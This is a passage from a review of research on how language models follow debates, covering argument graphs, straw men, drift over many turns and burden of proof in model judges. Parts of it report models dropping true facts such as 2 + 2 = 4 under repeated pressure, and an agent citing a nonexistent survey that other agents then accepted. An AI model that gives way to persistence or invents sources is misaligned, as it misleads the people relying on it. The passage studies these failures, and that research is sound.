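0.5 × (1 − *a*₁) × (1 − *a*₂) × …

If it has only supporters, with scores *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, its score is

1 − 0.5 × (1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × …

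An argument with both gets the average of the two results, and an argument with neither stays at 0.5.

The first three arguments of the bus-lane dispute are Ana's claim, the bus times that support it, and Ben's objection, which is treated as an attack on the bus times.

1. Nothing attacks or supports Ben's objection yet, so it scores 0.5.
2. The bus times score 0.5 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.25.
3. Ana's claim scores 1 − 0.5 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.625.

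Without the objection, the claim would have scored 0.75. Adding Ana's average from turn 5 as a second support raises it from 0.625 to 0.81. If a program links the average to Ben's objection instead, as in the mistake described earlier, the claim reaches only 0.69.

The models tested were GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet, Command R+ and Llama 3 70B. The debates were 19 short ones from DebatePedia, an online encyclopedia of pro and con arguments, and the three acts of *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury deciding a murder case. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the models' rankings and QuAD's. The correlation is 1 when the two rankings match and about 0 when they are unrelated.

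| Prompt | DebatePedia (13 arguments on average) | Act 1 (39 arguments) | Act 2 (33) | Act 3 (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.11 | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.25 |
| One example of a ranking | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| Three examples | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 |
| Step by step, no example | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Step by step, one worked example | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.43 |
| Step by step, three worked examples | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.43 |

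In the step-by-step versions, the model commented on each argument, wrote out the graph and then ranked the arguments. This improved results throughout, but results for the two long acts stayed well below those for the short one. Three acts of one play are weak evidence about the effect of length, though the short DebatePedia debates fit this pattern.

Argument length also affected the results. With the plain request, the correlation on DebatePedia was 0.42 for the shortest quarter of arguments, 0.11 for the third quarter and 0.24 for the longest. With three worked examples, all four quarters scored between 0.63 and 0.69. Even with the examples, position in the debate still mattered. The earliest quarter of each debate, where the opening claim usually is, scored 0.41, compared with 0.72 for the second quarter.

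A low correlation here doesn't always mean that a model misread the debate, because QuAD ignores what the arguments say. In a DebatePedia debate on random breath tests, one argument cites a report by the US Centers for Disease Control that checkpoints cut alcohol-related crashes by 20%. That argument scores 0.25 because somebody replied that repeat offenders are unlikely to be deterred. An unsourced remark that police catch most drunk drivers in other ways keeps its 0.5 because nobody answered it. A sensible reader might well rank the sourced argument higher. Four of the eight arguments also tie at 0.5, so a model asked for a strict ranking could only guess their order.

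QuAD doesn't penalise a change of subject either. Ana's remark about cyclists isn't linked to any other argument, so it would keep its score of 0.5 and rank above the bus times, which score 0.25. The test debates contain no such remarks. Going by the published totals, every argument except one per debate supports or attacks exactly one other, so they all lead back to a single main claim. A model can therefore do well on these debates without recognising a digression.

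### Rebuilding the graph

The graphs that the models wrote out along the way are a more direct test of whether they know who is answering what. Sanayei and colleagues counted a link as correct only if the model got both ends and the type right. On DebatePedia, the average F1 was 0.31 without examples, 0.54 with one worked example and 0.71 with three. On *Twelve Angry Men*, the corresponding averages were 0.36, 0.59 and 0.56. The drop from 0.59 to 0.56 is misleading because the one-example average excludes Command R+, which produced no valid graph in that setting. With three examples, GPT-4o recovered nine of the ten links in Act 3 but only 39% of those in Act 1.

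Some of these links are easy to guess. In the debate on breath tests, a program that connected every argument to the one before it would find four of the seven pairs without using the text, and the other three arguments connect to the opening claim. Sanayei and colleagues tested how much models rely on order by shuffling the arguments, without changing the graph, and asking Llama 3 70B to rank them again. With three worked examples, its correlation fell from 0.45 to 0.34 on DebatePedia and from 0.35 to 0.17 on the play. They conclude that models depend more on the natural flow of a dialogue than on its underlying structure. People would also find a shuffled debate harder to follow, because the order of turns in a real debate is good evidence of who is answering whom. Relying on order becomes a problem when somebody returns to an old point, as Ana does at turn 5.

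Larger Llama 3.1 models did better, with the 405-billion-parameter model ahead of the 70-billion one and the 8-billion one last. DeepSeek R1, which its developers trained to reason step by step, matched the best of the other models on the play but did worse than all of them on DebatePedia. That second result is hard to interpret because R1 often broke the required output format. All these models date from January 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how well current models would do, and the gap between short and long debates would be worth measuring again.

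### Straw men

A good graph would also expose a straw man, because the position under attack wouldn't match anything the other side had said. But most tests of fallacy detection don't include what the other side said. A model that saw only Ben's turn 8 could not tell whether it was a straw man or a fair reply. In one ArgBench task, the model sees a single sentence and chooses among 13 fallacies, including the "fallacy of extension" (attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's position). The best score among the three models that Ajjour and colleagues analysed in detail was 0.51.

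Personal attacks don't depend on earlier turns in this way, and the same three models detected them much better, with a best score of 0.87. The models did worst on US presidential debates, where they had to find fallacious passages in a longer text and name the type of fallacy. None scored above 0.13. Step-by-step reasoning often lowered scores on reasoning tasks, partly because Qwen3-32B ran out of space before answering in 78% of cases, and the researchers then assigned it a random label.

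Equivocation, using one word in two senses, raises the same difficulty. *Truth or Sophistry?* (2026), which tests how well models resist fallacies, defines it as a change of meaning within the same argument. The dishonest debaters in Barnes and Christiano's trials switched senses between turns, so each turn could look sound by itself.

A model can supply the missing context by guessing it. In *Large Language Models Are Better Logical Fallacy Reasoners*, Jeong, Jang and Park (2025) added likely counterarguments, explanations and the speaker's probable goal to the prompt. Across 29 types of fallacy, this raised F1 by as much as 0.60 for models without special training. Guessed context can help a model identify a faulty inference, but it can't establish what Ana said at turn 1.

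Comparing the wording of two turns isn't enough either, because a test that measured only similarity would miss the straw men that fool people most. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) cites research in which people often failed to notice straw men, and experiments in which a misrepresentation worked better when it stayed close to the original wording. For example, "Everybody's journey got shorter" shares more words with Ana's claim than a fair paraphrase might.

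### Evasive answers

Tests of evasion do include the other speaker, but only for one question. SemEval-2026 Task 6 was a competition to classify politicians' answers, using 3,756 question-answer pairs from White House interviews between 2006 and 2023. *ttda704 at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) lists three broad labels (clear reply, clear non-reply and ambivalent) and nine finer types, including dodging, deflection and the half-answer.

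An ensemble of prompted language models scored 80 out of 100 (macro-F1) on the three broad labels and 59 on the nine types, according to *CLaC at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026). *SG-UniBuc-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that agreement between the human annotators was 0.64 for the broad labels and 0.48 for the types, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. To allow for this disagreement, the scoring accepted any label an annotator had chosen.

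The models seem fairly good at noticing when a reply doesn't answer the question. They didn't have to work out which question it was replying to, because the organizers had already split long questions into parts and attached the answer to each part. Such pairs can leave out context needed to judge the answer, as the bus-lane dispute shows. When Ben asks in turn 2 how Ana knows, she gives him the bus times in turn 3. This is only half an answer, because her claim in turn 1 was about average journey times, but someone who saw only turns 2 and 3 would think she had answered him directly.

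A reader also can't tell from the labels whether an evasion matters. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) cites political research finding that politicians clearly answered only 39–46% of questions in televised interviews. If a listener counted every unclear answer as a lost point, politicians would lose a point on most questions.

### Reading whole debates

A few systems work on complete debates. *Conch* (2025), a tool for analysing competitive debates, uses OpenAI's o1 model to list the points on which the two sides clash and then mark the passages that refer to each one. Three experienced debaters checked the marking and found it 92.7% precise on average. This is a good result on a task that needs the whole text, though precision doesn't count the passages the model missed. The points are also very coarse, at two to four words each. A single point such as "Journey times" would cover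 Ana's claim, her retreat to the buses and Ben's distorted version of it.

In *Debatrix*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2024) tried using running notes to judge long debates with GPT-3.5, which could take in only about 16,000 tokens at once. The model read each speech along with its notes on the earlier ones, then added a new note. At the end, it named a winner from the notes alone. It made separate passes for arguments, sources, language and, in the longest debates, the clash between the sides.

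Those longest debates were 22 rounds from university championships, averaging about 15,000 tokens. Each had four teams, and the judge had to name a winning team. Debatrix was right 52% of the time, and GPT-4, which read the whole debate at once, was right 35% of the time. Liang and colleagues don't mention how simple baselines would perform. Sixteen of the 22 debates had two winning teams, and naming either counted as correct, so a random guess would have been right 43% of the time. Always choosing the team that spoke second would have been right 73% of the time. With so few debates, Debatrix's lead over random guessing could easily be due to chance.

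GPT-4's low score has a clearer cause. In 66 attempts, it never chose either opening team, and it chose the team with the final speech 56 times. Liang and colleagues suspect that it favoured whoever could rebut the others without being rebutted. A judge who tracked the burden of proof would have to check whether the final speech answered the other teams' arguments.

The notes also helped a little on 100 shorter written debates. Liang and colleagues measured error on a scale where a perfect record scores 0 and always announcing a tie scores 0.48. Debatrix scored 0.42, and GPT-4 scored between 0.45 and 0.47. A version of Debatrix that reread the earlier speeches in full, instead of the notes, scored 0.44. So condensing the speeches did no visible harm to the verdicts, but an error in the notes would be hard to correct because no later step in Debatrix went back to the original speech. A model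 that can read a whole debate at once, like GPT-4, could use both the notes and the transcript.

Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) ran a larger and more recent test, using speeches instead of debates. In *Debatable Intelligence*, they had 23 models rate 631 speeches of about 600 words from 1 to 5, and compared the ratings with those of 15 people per speech. Some models agreed with individual raters as closely as the raters agreed with each other, although the stronger models gave lower marks overall. The best model judges also rated speeches by GPT-4.1 above those of expert human debaters. All 631 were opening speeches, so none had an earlier speech to answer. A model could therefore match the human raters perfectly without being able to tell whether a second speech replied to the first. Sternlicht and colleagues describe judging debates over several turns as an open challenge.

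### When new talking points are good debating

A program that flagged every time a speaker changed topic would often flag the better debater. In *Conversational Flow in Oxford-style Debates*, Zhang, Kumar and colleagues (2016) studied 108 public debates from the American series *Intelligence Squared*. Two teams argue for and against a fixed motion, and the team that gains more audience support wins, much as in the Canadian programme that Walton described. The average debate has 117 turns and nearly 13,000 words.

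For each team, the researchers picked out the 20 words that most distinguished its opening statements from the other team's. Both teams used their own words less once the open discussion began, and the eventual winners cut back slightly more, though that difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.08). The evidence was stronger that winners took up more of the new words their opponents introduced during the discussion (*p* < 0.01). In a sample of 50 such words, the opposing team took up 26 to challenge the point and only 7 to support it.

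In the debate on the motion "Millennials don't stand a chance", for example, the team against the motion said in its opening that millennials volunteer more than any other generation. The team for the motion, which went on to win, later answered that millennials volunteer for their college applications or because their high school requires it. This answer departed from the team's prepared material about debt and college, but the team was still arguing for the motion.

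These patterns predicted the winner 63% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they explain only part of what wins a debate. They are also based on single words, and in 13 of the 50 sampled cases the reviewers didn't count the word as a real shared point, often because the speakers had used it for different ideas. Zhang and colleagues could treat new talking points as harmless because a moderator and a printed motion kept the claim from changing.

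Ana and Ben have neither. Ben still makes the same kind of move in turn 4, when he brings up cars, which Ana had not mentioned, and it is his best point. A program that measured drift by vocabulary would flag his objection because it introduces a new topic, but would miss Ana's retreat in turn 7 because she is talking about buses again.

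## How far models drift over many turns

Researchers use "drift" for at least four things, so a program that looks for it needs a definition. Suppose a council asks a panel of models whether the bus lane cut average journey times. The panel might start with the right answer and end with a wrong one. It might keep the right answer but spend its later turns on cyclists. A model defending a claim might give it up because its opponent has asked for more data a fifth time. Or the models on both sides might become more confident of winning with every turn. Each of these can happen without the others, so we learn little about the rest by measuring one.

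### Worse answers

*Stay Focused* (Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2025) introduced the term "problem drift" for a fall in answer quality over the rounds of a discussion between models. Three agents, all running Llama 3.1 70B but with different expert roles, worked on a task for seven rounds. In each round, every agent wrote one message, said whether it agreed with the current answer, and proposed a new one if it didn't. In the main experiments, the agents then voted on an answer.

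The measure, called FOCUS, is the change in the quality of that answer from one round to the next:

FOCUS*ᵣ* = *M*(answer in round *r*) − *M*(answer in round *r* − 1).

Here *M* compares an answer with a known correct one and gives a score from 0 to 1. A debate has drifted when its FOCUS values add up to less than zero, and it recovers if the running total gets back to zero or above. Suppose the right answer to the council's question is yes, and the panel votes like this:

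| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Score | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FOCUS | – | 0 | −1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | −1 |

The panel drifts in round 3, recovers in round 5 and drifts again in round 7. The total change is −1. This total always equals the last score minus the first, because the scores in between cancel out.

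Suppose the panel votes yes in all seven rounds but talks only about cyclists from round 4 on. Every FOCUS value is 0, so by this measure the panel never drifts.

FOCUS can also count harmless rewording as drift. For translations, summaries and paraphrases, *M* is the similarity to a reference text, and any fall in *M* counts, however small. In one translation debate, the agents kept arguing about whether to change "statement" to "assertion". The change hardly affects the meaning but can lower the score, because the reference uses "statement". Counting such rewording as drift probably explains much of the difference between the first three tasks in the table and the others.

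| Task | Drifted at some point | Recovered, of those that drifted | Worse in round 7 than in round 1 | Better in round 7 than in round 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 89% | 20% | 70% | 27% |
| Translation | 76% | 9% | 70% | 13% |
| Summarising | 75% | 19% | 54% | 38% |
| Following precise instructions | 21% | 45% | 12% | 6% |
| Filling a gap in a sentence | 15% | 39% | 9% | 7% |
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 13% | 26% | 9% | 4% |
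| Algebra problems | 8% | 39% | 5% | 4% |
| Questions that need several steps | 7% | 19% | 6% | 4% |

On all ten tasks in the study, debates got worse more often than they improved. Drift is less common on multiple-choice questions but more harmful, because the agents replace a right answer with a wrong one.

The set-up encouraged pointless changes. In 99% of debates the agents first agreed within two rounds, but they had to continue to the seventh. A formal dialogue model would have ended the discussion once nobody disagreed. No agent had a side to defend or a burden of proof to meet, because the prompt told every agent to improve the current answer. Every prompt also repeated the original task, so the agents can't have lost track of the question. But they saw only the current answer and the previous round's messages, so they may well have lost track of the reasons for an earlier answer.

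Eight experts in language processing read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked every error label that applied. They marked lack of progress in 60 cases, low-quality feedback in 45 and lack of clarity in 43. In 29 cases they found none of the listed errors. They chose the label for going off topic in 35 cases, but it also covered ignoring instructions, so they judged that at most about a fifth of these worsening debates had left the subject. They saw only two rounds of each debate, and only one expert read each excerpt.

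Becker and colleagues also tried a version of FOCUS that compares the text of each round with the task description instead of scoring the answer. Its scores had almost no correlation with the original's (0.024). Comparing texts is a crude way to detect a change of subject, but the result fits the experts' labels. Discussions can get worse and stray from the topic independently of each other.

The remedies are weaker than the article's abstract suggests. DRIFTJudge prompts the same model to judge whether the latest answer is worse than the one before. On the exam questions, it caught 57% of the drifting rounds, but only 15% of its alarms were right. Its accuracy was 91%, but these figures imply that only about 2% of rounds drifted, so a program that never raised an alarm would have been right about 98% of the time.

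DRIFTPolicy adds a fourth agent, which reads a list of common errors and advises the others. The article's text gives the share of drifting debates it fixed as 31%, but the article's counts fall from 49.0 to 39.7 per run, which is 19%. Running the bad round again lowered the count further, to 35.7. Both tests used the correct answers to decide when to step in, which nobody could do in practice.

When DRIFTJudge made that decision instead, the results were mixed:

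| Model and remedy | Accuracy in round 1 | Accuracy in round 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, none | 60.3% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DRIFTPolicy | 63.3% | 60.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, round run again | 59.0% | 56.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, none | 42.9% | 39.2% |
| Qwen2 7B, DRIFTPolicy | 40.2% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2 7B, round run again | 42.3% | 38.1% |

Neither remedy can improve the first answer, so the differences in round 1 are probably due to chance. With Qwen2, debates ended with almost the same score with or without DRIFTPolicy. The loss was smaller with DRIFTPolicy, at 0.8 points (0.08 in the text) instead of 3.7, because those debates started with a lower score. When the agents edited a shared draft instead of voting, both remedies increased Llama's loss.

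Both models date from 2024. The newer gpt-5-mini looks much worse in a supplementary run, where 59% of debates on the exam questions ended on a worse answer. But by the same count, none of the 355 debates held the right answer for all seven rounds. That is hard to believe of such a capable model, so a scoring fault seems a more likely explanation than drift.

### New topics and old arguments

The obvious way to detect a changed topic is to measure how relevant each turn is to the motion. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, took a related measurement of how much later turns return to earlier arguments. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debated 71 motions from university championships in six languages over eight turns. Another model broke each turn into one to four claims. Each claim's score is its similarity to the closest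 earlier claim in the same debate, with 1 meaning practically identical.

English debates scored 0.66 on average, and scores rose as the debates went on, partly because later claims have more earlier ones to match. The score agrees only weakly with human readers on individual pairs of claims (a correlation of 0.195), so the readers' labels are more informative. Based on those labels, about 21% of claims in English and 17% in Chinese substantively repeated an earlier one. The figure is about 55% in both languages if partial repetitions and extensions are included.

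Repetition is a fault in a debate, but it can also be a sign that a side is sticking to its claim. In a debate about art, GPT-5.5 said in turn 4 that the quality of art "can be assessed objectively". In turn 6 its teammate DeepSeek said that it "can be evaluated objectively". The pair scores 0.997. The second speech added nothing on this point, but the team was still defending its earlier claim. Ana's remark about cyclists would get a low score and pass as new material.

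A good rebuttal can also score high because it has to mention the claim it attacks. Lai had a model sort 200 of the most similar pairs by function, and it labelled 35% as rebuttals, 36.5% as refinements and 28.5% as plain restatements. In one Arabic debate, the last two speakers argued opposite sides but made nearly the same claim, that legal expertise and international trust are no reason to exclude the poor. Somebody keeping commitment stores would have recorded this as a point of agreement.

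An instruction to add something new in each turn lowered the similarity in every language. Marks from a judge model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, showed no sign that the instruction pushed the debaters off the subject, but they did not include a separate mark for relevance to the motion. The marks for engagement with the other side and with unresolved points rose by 0.7 on a ten-point scale in English and by 0.1 in Chinese, where the gain could be chance.

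Lai's main finding is that Chinese debates score higher for similarity than English ones. Most of that difference disappeared when Lai translated the Chinese debates into English and scored them again, so it comes more from how the software represents Chinese than from how the models argue. In every language, the debaters received the motion and the full history before each turn, so they were less likely to lose track of the claim than Ana and Ben, who have neither a printed motion nor a transcript.

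Conversations between models can stop being arguments when they have no set motion to debate. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that models rebut and hedge more in early turns, and agree more, elaborate more and sound more positive in late ones.

### Giving up a position

Agreement at the end of a conversation may mean that one side was convinced or only that it stopped resisting. In *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) tested whether models stop resisting when they have no good reason to. They used five facts, including that the Earth is round and that 2 + 2 = 4. For each fact, the model first rejected a statement that contradicted it. The researchers then pressed the model for up to 20 turns to change its mind, without offering any evidence against the fact itself.

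All 16 models gave way in at least one conversation. The eight available in October 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of their successors from February 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, withstood challenges that had worked on the older models. Sokol and colleagues then tried further challenges until the newer models gave way too.

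The experiment shows that this failure can happen but doesn't measure how often. Each model had five conversations about each fact, and failing in one counted the same as failing in all five. Suspending judgement counted the same as asserting the falsehood. The article is also inconsistent about whether a conversation stopped as soon as the model gave way or always ran for 20 turns. A model that corrects itself a turn later has a much smaller problem than one that never does, and only conversations that continued could show the difference.

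Sokol and colleagues observe that the models held a position while they had a rebuttal and gave up the position when they had none. They say that for these models it is "argument all the way down". Prakken's rules would require a debater to do much the same, unless the players had agreed beforehand on facts that neither may question. Without such facts, a debater would have to prove even elementary arithmetic to anyone who kept asking. People might also give way under the same treatment, but the study did not test them.

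A model should give way to a good argument. If Ben showed that nearby roadworks had ended in the week the lane opened, Ana should stop saying that the lane *cut* journey times until she could rule the roadworks out. If he demands a year of data for the third time, he has given her no new reason to withdraw the claim. To test whether a model is responding to reasons or to persistence, researchers can keep the number of turns the same and change what the critic says. Withdrawing the claim in 60% of conversations with a sound objection and 5% of those with only repetition would show a response to reasons, while a rate of 60% in both would show a response to persistence.

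Sokol and colleagues ran only the half of this test that had no sound objections. Guo and colleagues' experiment with medical questions comes closer to the full test because it included both right and wrong suggestions. The models adopted both kinds about equally often.

One of Becker and colleagues' debates belongs in neither group. The agents were asked what share of 13- to 15-year-olds in China had been in a physical fight at school in the past year, as of 2015. They had the right answer, 19%, until one of them cited a nonexistent 2015 survey report that put the share at 29%. A second agent, in the role of a World Health Organization data analyst, vouched for the report, and in the next round all three agreed on 29%. A real survey would have justified changing the answer. Their mistake was about the burden of proof, because nobody asked the agent who cited the report to show that it existed.

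### When both sides expect to win

A debater with an assigned side can err in the other direction. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (Prasad and Nguyen, 2025), ten models debated six policy motions in three rounds: an opening, a rebuttal and a final speech. After each speech, both debaters stated their chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two figures should add up to 100%, and the average over all debaters should be 50%.

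| Opponent and conditions | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the final speech | Both sides ended above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% of debates |
| A copy of itself | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| A copy, with both estimates public | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |
| A copy, told the chance is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | None |

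People also start debates with high confidence. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65% on average, though individual estimates varied far more than the models' did. The rise in the models' confidence is harder to excuse, because one debater may have good reason to become more confident, but both sides can't be right to do so.

The timing of the estimates partly excuses them. Each debater gave its estimate after making its best points in its own speech but before seeing the opponent's speech for that round. It could still have allowed for the opponent being in the same position. Even the models that knew they faced a copy of themselves and had an even chance of winning raised their estimates after the rebuttal.

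In most debates between different models, both sides ended up sure that they were ahead. Unclear burdens don't explain this overconfidence, because the researchers had rewritten the motions to state what each side had to prove, and the prompts told debaters to quote the exact claim they were attacking. At least one side must have misjudged its position, but the confidence estimates don't show how. It may have overlooked an unanswered objection, or noticed it and assumed a judge wouldn't mind. The models date from early 2025 or before, and stronger ones may judge their chances better.

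Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave up plain facts under user pressure in the experiment on core beliefs, also took part in this one. Here it put its chance of beating another model at 67% before reading the other side's case. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the contrast suggests that a model's role affects how firmly it holds a position at least as much as the arguments do. Debaters this confident have little reason to concede, so many of their debates would end in draws under PERSUASIO's rules.

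### When the question arrives in pieces

In the experiments above, the models were given the whole question. In Laban and colleagues' experiment, models had to piece it together from several messages and did much worse. *SeDT* (2026), which builds on that work, reports that models give too little attention to turns in the middle of a conversation, even when those turns contain essential conditions. In the bus-lane dispute, a judge who passed over the middle would miss both Ben's promise at turn 4 to accept a figure for all travellers and Ana's figure at turn 5.

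Training helps a great deal with this. Chen and colleagues raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on tasks given in pieces from 44.7% to 71.7%, partly by teaching it to put off answering until it had enough information. The model reached 70.1% when it learned from postponements it had written itself, so it didn't need a stronger model to teach it. A judge can likewise wait until the end to decide whether "average" means per traveller or per vehicle, but a debater has to reply at every turn. The result is better evidence that training can correct the weakness than of how much of it remains in the best models of late 2026, because the model tested is small and dates from 2024.

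Drift can level off as a conversation gets longer. *Drift No More?* (2025) found this in rewriting tasks and simulated customer-service conversations, where reminders at turns 4 and 7 changed the level at which drift settled. That is encouraging for a moderator who can repeat the motion from time to time. But one shift can be enough to ruin a debate. If Ana switches from average times to bus times at turn 7 and defends the buses for the next fifty turns, she is defending the wrong claim throughout, even though her drift has levelled off.

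## Do models put the burden of proof on the right side?

A judge can remember the original claim for fifty turns and still reach the wrong verdict by putting the burden of proof on the wrong side. Suppose a judge has read all ten turns of Ana and Ben's dispute and thinks there is a 60% chance that the lane cut average journey times. To decide who won, the judge also needs a default verdict for when neither side has made its case, and a threshold for how sure it must be before departing from that default. Researchers can measure both from the judge's decisions, without asking what it understands by "burden of proof".

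### Where the threshold comes from

The threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Let *a* be the cost of accepting a false claim, *r* the cost of rejecting a true one, and *p* the probability that the claim is true. Accepting the claim costs (1 − *p*)*a* on average, and rejecting it costs *pr*. Accepting is therefore better when (1 − *p*)*a* < *pr*, which rearranges to

*p* > *a* / (*a* + *r*).

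If wrongly finding for Ana is four times as bad as wrongly finding against her, the threshold is 0.8, and a judge who is 60% sure of her claim should find against her. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5 and she wins. *OBJECTION! Lawyer Agents Mitigate Guilty Bias in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Jeong and Lee, 2026) starts from the maxim that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is therefore ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 0.91.

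Moving the burden to the other side swaps the weights given to the two kinds of mistake. If Ben had to prove to the same 0.8 standard that the lane did not cut journey times, Ana's claim would stand unless its probability fell below 0.2. Who has the burden therefore affects the outcome only when the probability is between 0.2 and 0.8. At a standard of 0.5, it matters only when the evidence is exactly balanced. A test made up of cases where the evidence strongly favors one side can't show whether a model assigns the burden correctly.

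The formula doesn't set the starting probability. A judge who believed beforehand that nine in ten bus lanes cut journey times would accept Ana's claim before she had given any reason. Courts avoid this by requiring whoever makes a claim to meet a burden of production first.

Courts also resist putting numbers on their standards. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) describes *McCullough v. State*, a 1983 Nevada case in which the trial judge told the jury that "beyond a reasonable doubt" was about seven and a half on a scale of ten. The state's supreme court reversed the decision and called the concept "inherently qualitative".

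Claims with several parts cause another difficulty. Ana has to show that the average fell and that the lane caused the fall. If the parts are independent and each has a 60% chance of being true, each meets the civil standard, but the chance that both are true is only 36%. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026) argues that the law requires each part to meet the standard separately, so a court needn't compute the joint probability. Anyone who writes a prompt for a model judge has to choose whether to apply the standard to each part or to the whole claim.

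### Why accuracy can hide a misplaced burden

If 80% of claims are true, a judge who accepts everything is right 80% of the time. Youden's *J* exposes such a judge. Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects, and

*J* = sensitivity + specificity − 1.

Here are two imaginary judges who each decide 100 claims, 80 of them true:

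| Judge | True claims accepted | False claims rejected | Accuracy | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0 |
| Weighs the evidence | 60 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 76% | 0.55 |

The second judge is less accurate but far more useful, because its verdicts depend on whether the claims are true.

*J* doesn't measure whether a judge leans toward accepting or rejecting claims. A judge who accepts 90% of true claims and 40% of false ones has a *J* of 0.5, and so does one who accepts 60% and 10%. If half the claims are true and wrongly accepting a claim does four times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one, the first judge's mistakes do more than twice as much harm as the second's.

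*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of when models choose to act, uses two measures from signal detection theory to separate these things. If *H* is the share of true claims accepted, *F* is the share of false claims accepted, and *z* converts a share into a position on the bell curve, then

*d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*) and *c* = −½(*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)).

The two judges have the same *d*′, about 1.5, so they are equally good at telling true claims from false ones. But *c*, which is positive for a stricter judge, is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. A study that reports only accuracy, or only *J*, can miss this difference.

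### Default verdicts in criminal cases

Jeong and Lee come closest to measuring a default verdict. They gave descriptions of criminal cases to small models from 2024 and asked whether the defendant was guilty. Their most realistic dataset has 3,412 judgments from South Korean courts. In the first of three set-ups, a structured prompt took the model through the offence, any justification for it, and the defendant's responsibility. In the second, the model debated its own sampled answers. In the third, called OBJECTION, a copy of the model argued as a defence lawyer at each step, and the model acting as judge then reconsidered.

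The values of *J* in the table follow from the two published error rates.

| Model | Set-up | Innocent convicted | Guilty acquitted | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Structured prompt | 84% | 10% | 0.06 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Debate | 43% | 5% | 0.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Defence lawyer | 17% | 31% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Structured prompt | 37% | 45% | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Debate | 8% | 71% | 0.22 |
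| Llama 3.1 8B | Defence lawyer | 46% | 19% | 0.35 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Structured prompt | 90% | 1% | 0.09 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Debate | 37% | 51% | 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Defence lawyer | 30% | 36% | 0.34 |

With the structured prompt, Gemma convicted nearly everyone. With Qwen, debate and the defence lawyer have the same *J*, but debate convicted two and a half times as many innocent people. Anyone who would rather let ten guilty people go free than convict one innocent person should therefore prefer the lawyer. With Llama, though, the lawyer raised wrongful convictions from 37% to 46%.

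Jeong and Lee's headline result is a fall in wrongful convictions from 83% to 17%. The 83% comes from a model that other researchers had trained on invented acquittals. It convicted only 50% of the guilty, giving it a *J* of −0.33, so reversing all its verdicts would have improved them. When Jeong and Lee added their lawyer to this model on another dataset, it acquitted 99.6% of the guilty and 99.6% of the innocent, so its default verdict had shifted from conviction to acquittal.

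Jeong and Lee describe the lawyer as shifting the burden of proof, and one comparison on another dataset supports this. Removing the lawyer from the Qwen set-up raised wrongful convictions from 23% to 39% and cut wrongful acquittals from 22% to 2%, while *J* barely changed (0.55 with the lawyer, 0.59 without). So the lawyer mostly raised the threshold for conviction, which Jeong and Lee describe as making verdicts "fairer rather than sharper".

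The experiment still isn't a clean test of the burden of proof, because the lawyer also gives the judge new arguments. A bigger problem is that the case descriptions are, by Jeong and Lee's account, prosecution narratives written to justify guilt. A judge who reads only the prosecution's story, told as fact, might convict even under a very strict standard. The effect may also be smaller in stronger models. GPT-4.1 mini convicted 60% of the innocent Korean defendants with the structured prompt and 58% with the lawyer.

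### Choosing between two advocates

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models as Legal Decision Tools*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) had 20 model set-ups judge 15 appeals on which the real judges had disagreed, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models wrote arguments for each party, and the judge saw arguments from both sides. Suttle and Lillis presented the facts as settled and asked which party should prevail. Their prompt didn't mention a burden or standard of proof, and they didn't vary which party had to persuade the judge.

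Their results show that the choice of advocate and the order of the parties can also decide a case. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of trials, depending on the judge. Reversing the order of the parties changed the winner in 11% of trials with Gemini 3.1 Pro and in 58% with GPT-5 nano on its lowest reasoning setting. A party that wins only because of the order hasn't met a burden of proof.

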